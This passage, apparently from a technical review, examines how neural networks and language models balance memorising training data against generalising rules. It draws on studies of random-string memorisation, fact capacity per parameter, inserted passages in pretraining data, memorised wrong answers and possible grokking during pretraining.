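| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160 but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell more on rare kinds of fact than on common ones. It fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies but hardly changed on the largest cities of countries.

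Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised its sums or calculated them by a precise method that relies on rarely used directions. Their edit separates directions that few examples use from those that many use, which doesn't quite separate stored answers from computed ones. They also warn that deleted memories may come back after further training.

### What "separate" can mean

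The strictest separation would be for memorising and generalising to use different weights. Varma's observations are evidence against this, at least in small networks that learn clock arithmetic. The two may use different layers, depending on the training method and the data. There is stronger evidence that they use different directions in large networks, though the separation is only a matter of degree. In Chatterjee's networks, they are separate only in behaviour. We can measure how much an answer depends on its own training example, but the network has no memorising part to remove.

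The theory of competing circuits requires less separation than it assumes. Weight decay has to penalise the two circuits separately, but it can do so even if they share weights. In the example with four weights, the squares of the weights add up to 20 for the whole layer, 16 for the part with the 2s and 4 for the part with the 1s. The penalty therefore splits exactly, even though both parts use every weight. This works whenever the parts are at right angles to each other, as Merullo and colleagues' components are by construction. The theory also requires the network's logits to be the sum of the two circuits' logits, which is harder to guarantee. If a ReLU unit receives input from both parts, their sum determines whether it is active, so removing the stored answers can also change what the rule produces.

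## Do these accounts hold for language models trained on text?

Most of the evidence for the five accounts comes from clock arithmetic and labelled photographs. Text mixes rules, such as verb endings, with separate facts, such as the capitals of countries, and exact wording, such as song lyrics, which a model has either stored or not. In clock arithmetic, learning the rule removes almost all of the training loss. No rule predicts every next word in text, so a language model always has some training loss left that it could remove only by memorising.

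Language models also train on most of their text only about once, while the networks in the grokking experiments went through their training sets hundreds or thousands of times. In a single pass, a model's loss on a passage just before training on it measures how well it predicts new text. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) point out in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* that the training loss may level off before the model reaches the later data. A low loss on a passage therefore doesn't show that the model has stored it. To address this problem, researchers control what there is to memorise by using random strings, artificial facts, inserted passages or wrong answers.

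### Memorising random strings

In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained existing language models with 70 million to 13 billion parameters to reproduce strings of up to 1,024 random letters. In the main experiments, they trained a model on one string for 100 epochs and measured how many letters it predicted correctly from the letters before them.

Most models went through two phases. Pythia-1B took about eight epochs to learn which letters the string used, and until then it did no better than guessing among those letters. It began to memorise which letter came where only after that. This fits Arpit and colleagues' claim that networks learn shared patterns before individual examples. Llama2-13B skipped the guessing phase when the strings used Latin letters, because it could infer the alphabet from about 100 letters of context.

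Strings that contained more information took fewer epochs to memorise. A string of 1,024 letters contains about 4,800 bits if the alphabet has 26 equally common letters, but only 1,024 bits if it has two. The models memorised the 26-letter strings completely, while Pythia-1B had not finished memorising the two-letter strings after 100 epochs. Making one of the 26 letters much more common also slowed memorisation, so alphabet size was not the cause.

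One possible reason is that a few letters identify a position more reliably when the string is less predictable. Any five-letter sequence occurs about 32 times in a two-letter string of this length, but a 26-letter string is unlikely to contain the same five letters twice. Speicher and colleagues found that a short run of preceding letters was often enough for a model to recall the next one, as long as the rest of the context used letters in the usual proportions. But making short runs more informative did not by itself make strings easier to memorise, so this can't be the full explanation. The researchers measured training time and not the number of bits stored, which doesn't establish their further conclusion that models don't store strings by compressing them.

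Models forgot old strings as they memorised new ones, but they became faster at memorising. Pythia-1B needed 29 epochs to reach 99% accuracy on its first 26-letter string, but only 8 epochs for a new string after memorising 15 others. Forgetting slowed too. When the researchers mixed random strings into ordinary text, models memorised them more slowly but went through the same phases.

### Why later strings take less time

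Speicher and colleagues do not settle what causes the speed-up. Nguyen and colleagues, whose networks showed the same speed-up on random binary strings, suggest that it occurs because the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, learn a general way to identify a string, while the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, store its digits.

One experiment used one-layer networks that had switched to new strings and forgotten the old ones. When the researchers restored the feed-forward weights from before the switch and kept the new attention weights, the network could again predict the old strings better than chance, without further training. The new attention weights therefore still worked with the old stored digits. Simple classifiers given the attention layer's output could also tell new strings apart with over 80% accuracy, but they did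 much worse when given the feed-forward output. Networks with attention switched off failed to learn the strings at all.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how quickly memorising speeds up. The string of rank k, where rank 1 is the most common, makes up a share of the training data proportional to 1/k. Its memorisation takes a number of presentations proportional to k^(−α), so it happens at a training time proportional to

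k^(−α) ÷ (1/k) = k^(1−α)

If the number of bits stored per update grows as t^β, the total stored by time t grows as t^(β+1). A string's share of this total has to reach 100 bits, whatever its rank, so (1 − α)(β + 1) = 1 and

β = α/(1 − α)

In the 12-layer networks, α was about 0.7, which gives β = 2.3. Doubling the training time would make memorising about five times as fast. In the one-layer networks, α was about 0.85 and β about 5.7. The estimates of β are rough because β changes quickly as α approaches 1. The speed-up eventually stops, though it lasts longer in larger networks.

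Pretraining complicates the account based on speed. Speicher and colleagues found that pretrained language models memorise faster than untrained ones, whereas Song and Ye measured memorisation time in networks that started from random weights. A time measured from random weights may greatly overestimate how long a model takes to memorise after it has trained on a lot of text.

### Facts stored per parameter

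Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much language models can store of artificial facts in a form like (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). Such facts resemble random labels, because knowing one country's capital doesn't reveal another's. Across several controlled datasets, models stored at most 2 bits of facts per parameter, and reducing the precision of the weights to 8 bits didn't lower this limit. At this rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. If each fact had 200 equally likely answers and so took 7.6 bits, the model could store about 1.8 billion facts.

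A model reaches this limit only if it sees each fact many times. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), reaching 2 bits takes about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, and 100 exposures give only 1 bit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 epochs. Many facts in ordinary text appear far less often than that, so a model may fail to learn a fact even though it has the capacity to store it.

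Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored significantly more knowledge when each training text began with the name of its website. The models could then learn which sites contained more facts and use more of their capacity for text from those sites.

Researchers have also measured storage in adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original language model stays unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per adapter parameter for random sequences on the model Qwen2.5-1.5B, and notes that the true capacity may be higher. On a smaller model, an adapter trained on the largest dataset learned only the general statistics of random tokens. The code length of an unseen sequence fell from 1,068 bits to about 840. No training sequence had a code length below the 704 bits that uniform guessing needs, so the measured storage was zero. This resembles the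 guessing phase that Speicher and colleagues observed.

The fact-storage experiments support the claim that capacity grows with the number of parameters. They don't test whether a language model starts to generalise when that capacity is full. The main evidence for that is still the double descent that Morris and colleagues found in models trained on text.

### Known passages in large training sets

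For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted known texts into the training data of much larger models. Their main experiment used eight models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English. Only half of the models had texts inserted into their training data. The inserted texts included book passages, invented biographies and questions from standard tests. The researchers chose at random which texts to insert and how often, usually 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the inserted texts, to keep the number of copies accurate.

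The inserted texts totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised the texts less well on nearly all tests when it trained on the larger set of 500 billion tokens. At a given training-set size, the larger model memorised more than the smaller one and needed fewer copies.

Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training set. The results support the claim that the same number of copies produces less memorisation in a larger training set, but comparing equal numbers of copies doesn't show that only the ratio matters. If it did, 64 copies in 500 billion tokens (12.8 per 100 billion) should produce almost as much memorisation as 16 copies in 100 billion.

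The timing of the copies also mattered. The researchers trained six more models, each with 1 billion parameters and on 100 billion tokens, and inserted the texts only during certain parts of training. The final model showed no memorisation of texts that appeared only in the first quarter. It memorised more when the copies appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. The models were the same size and trained on the same amount of data, so a fixed capacity can't explain the difference. Later training apparently overwrote the early texts, as it did the random strings.

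The inserted test questions show how narrow this memorising can be. On three of the tests, a single copy of a question was enough to raise the accuracy of models trained on 100 billion tokens. But training on some questions did little or nothing to improve accuracy on other questions from the same test. For WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the researchers inserted some questions in multiple-choice form and later tested the models on them as fill-in-the-blank sentences. Accuracy on these questions could fall as the number of copies rose.

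The biographies gave a different result. With 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could supply missing personal details with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt included most of the biography, but did much worse with only the person's name. Inserting many paraphrases instead of many exact copies made the larger model better at answering from the name alone. The varied wording had helped it store the fact in a form it could use in new sentences, which a definition of memorising as exact recitation would not cover.

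### Wrong answers built on right ones

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, studied how small transformers memorise wrong answers while learning a rule. In one task, the models trained on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. The researchers gave 5% of the sums an answer with every digit wrong, such as 7143 for 3012 + 2473. In the other task, the models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require combining two facts.

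The models learned the rule before they memorised the exceptions. By step 4,000, the addition model gave the right answer to nearly all the sums with wrong labels, although it had never trained on those right answers. After about step 5,000, it began to give those wrong labels instead. By the end of training, it had memorised nearly all of them and still solved new sums almost perfectly. The question-answering model followed a similar course.

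Even then, the addition model still computed the right answers internally. Du and colleagues applied the network's final output step to its activity after each layer and checked only the first digit of the answer. For sums with wrong labels, the activity after layer 2 gave the right digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10%. After layer 3, it gave the memorised digit almost every time.

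The memorised answers also depended on the rule's intermediate steps. If Adam's mentor is Drew and Drew has a crush on Helen, the model needs to identify Drew to work out that Adam's mentor has a crush on Helen. A lookup table could store a wrong answer for the whole question without using Drew. When the researchers removed the information about Drew from the network's activity, the memorised answers became less likely, though the effect was smaller than on right answers to new questions.

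In the addition model, memorising slightly changed neurons that the model already used to add. For example, one neuron normally responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. For 3536 + 4028, which equals 7564 but was labelled 6108, its activity fell from 2.07 to 0.18 after memorisation. When the researchers restored neurons to their earlier activity, the memorised answers became much weaker, but this hardly affected new sums.

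These results contradict the assumption that memorising and generalising circuits work independently. They also mean that counting stored answers by disabling the rule will give too low a count if some of those answers rely on part of the rule, because they will disappear with it. However, the experiment used wrong answers, and a model may store an answer differently when it agrees with the rule. The models were also small and trained only on artificial tasks, so larger models trained on ordinary text may behave differently.

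*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports the same order in a separate experiment with real text. Diffusion models learned to fill in missing letters in text8, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. At first, the loss fell on both the training text and new text. Later the two losses diverged, and the models began to produce exact or nearly exact copies of training text. This resembles Bonnaire and colleagues' result for pictures of faces.

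### Delayed generalisation during pretraining

It is less clear whether language models grok during pretraining, their initial training on large amounts of text. Li and colleagues examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model, from a training run that used most of its data only once. They counted a training text as memorised when its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They compared this memorisation with the model's results on tests of mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge.

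Different texts reached a low loss at different times, and test results usually improved later. Mathematics and coding results improved only after many more texts had reached a low loss than were needed for the other two subjects. Li and colleagues call this "local grokking", because each group of texts has its own delay. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and they also found that the subnetworks selected for different texts became more alike after the losses on those texts had levelled off.

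The evidence for a change from memorising to generalising is weak. A low loss can come from general knowledge of the language, so texts counted as memorised may not have been stored. The researchers also grouped test questions by when the model began to give consistently correct answers, which guarantees a rise in accuracy at about that time. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) adds that the test results were obtained after extra fine-tuning, so pretraining may not be the only cause of the delay.

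Muckatira and colleagues looked for a delay in how models learn grammar. They trained models with 35 million, 60 million and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text. At checkpoints saved every 100 steps, they tested whether the model gave a higher probability to a correct sentence, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch", than to the same sentence with "sketches". They separated the test sentences by whether the key phrase, correct or incorrect, appeared word for word in the training text.

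The main model, with 60 million parameters, reached 80% accuracy earlier on sentences with phrases from the training text than on other sentences. For the five kinds of grammar in the final analysis, the delay was usually between 100 and 900 steps. For each kind, the delay in at least two training runs was significantly longer than the delays the researchers got by dividing the same sentences at random 1,000 times. A sixth kind showed no delay, and the researchers left it out of the main analysis.

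This is a more direct test than the one on OLMoE, but it doesn't show that the model first memorised phrases and then learned a rule. Even though the sentences were divided at random, phrases that appear in the training text may contain more common words, which a model learns sooner. A phrase also counted as part of the training text if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so the model may have passed the test on some phrases before training on them. The researchers warn that the model had probably encountered the same grammatical rules in other phrases. The delays were also much shorter than in the best-known examples of grokking.

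### Looking for a critical dataset size

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, looked for a critical dataset size in text classification. They trained one-layer transformers to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. To produce grokking, they made the starting weights ten times as large as usual and used weak weight decay. The model fitted its training reviews early, but its accuracy on new reviews stayed at about 50% before jumping to about 87% after some 350,000 steps.

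As the training set grew, test accuracy rose from about 67% to about 80%, a much more gradual change than in clock arithmetic. Networks took longest to generalise when the training set was of intermediate size. With Yelp reviews, cutting the training set to a tenth of its size lowered performance by only about 5%. Reviews contain many partial clues, such as the word "terrible", so a network can generalise to some extent without finding a complete rule.

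Zhu and colleagues define the critical size as the smallest training set from which a network reaches its usual final accuracy, whereas Varma and colleagues' critical size depends on how the two circuits compare in weight size. A threshold in accuracy could have other causes, so the IMDB results don't confirm Varma and colleagues' theory. Larger networks also needed more reviews to generalise. Except in very small networks, this is unlikely to be because a network must fill its capacity before it generalises. IMDB has only 50,000 labelled reviews, with one bit per label, so 100,000 parameters could store all the labels at 0.5 bits per parameter.

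### Which predictions still need testing on text

The table compares the five accounts with experiments on language models and text classifiers. The last column lists predictions that these experiments do not test.

| Account | Supporting results | Not tested by these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Networks can store any labels | Language models can fit random strings | Whether regularisation explains why language models generalise |
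| Shared patterns come first | Models learn letter frequencies before strings, and addition before wrong answers | Whether the same order holds for rules and single passages in one-pass pretraining |
| Circuits compete on weight size | Text classifiers need enough data to generalise well | Whether weight decay leaves the critical size unchanged, and whether a model loses a rule when its training set shrinks |
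| Networks memorise until they are full | Storage grows with model size, and inserted texts are memorised less in larger training sets | Whether full capacity causes generalisation in large models |
| The faster process wins | Some models learn a rule first and memorise later | Whether separate measurements of the two times predict the order on text |

Subject-verb agreement would be a good test case for an ungrokking experiment. Researchers could train a model until it chose the right verb form for new subjects, then continue training on a small part of the same text and test it on subjects missing from that part. Repeating this with different strengths of weight decay would test both predictions listed for competing circuits. Almost any passage of English contains many examples of agreement, so the researchers would have to limit the number of different examples without making the text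 so repetitive that the model forgot the rule for some other reason.
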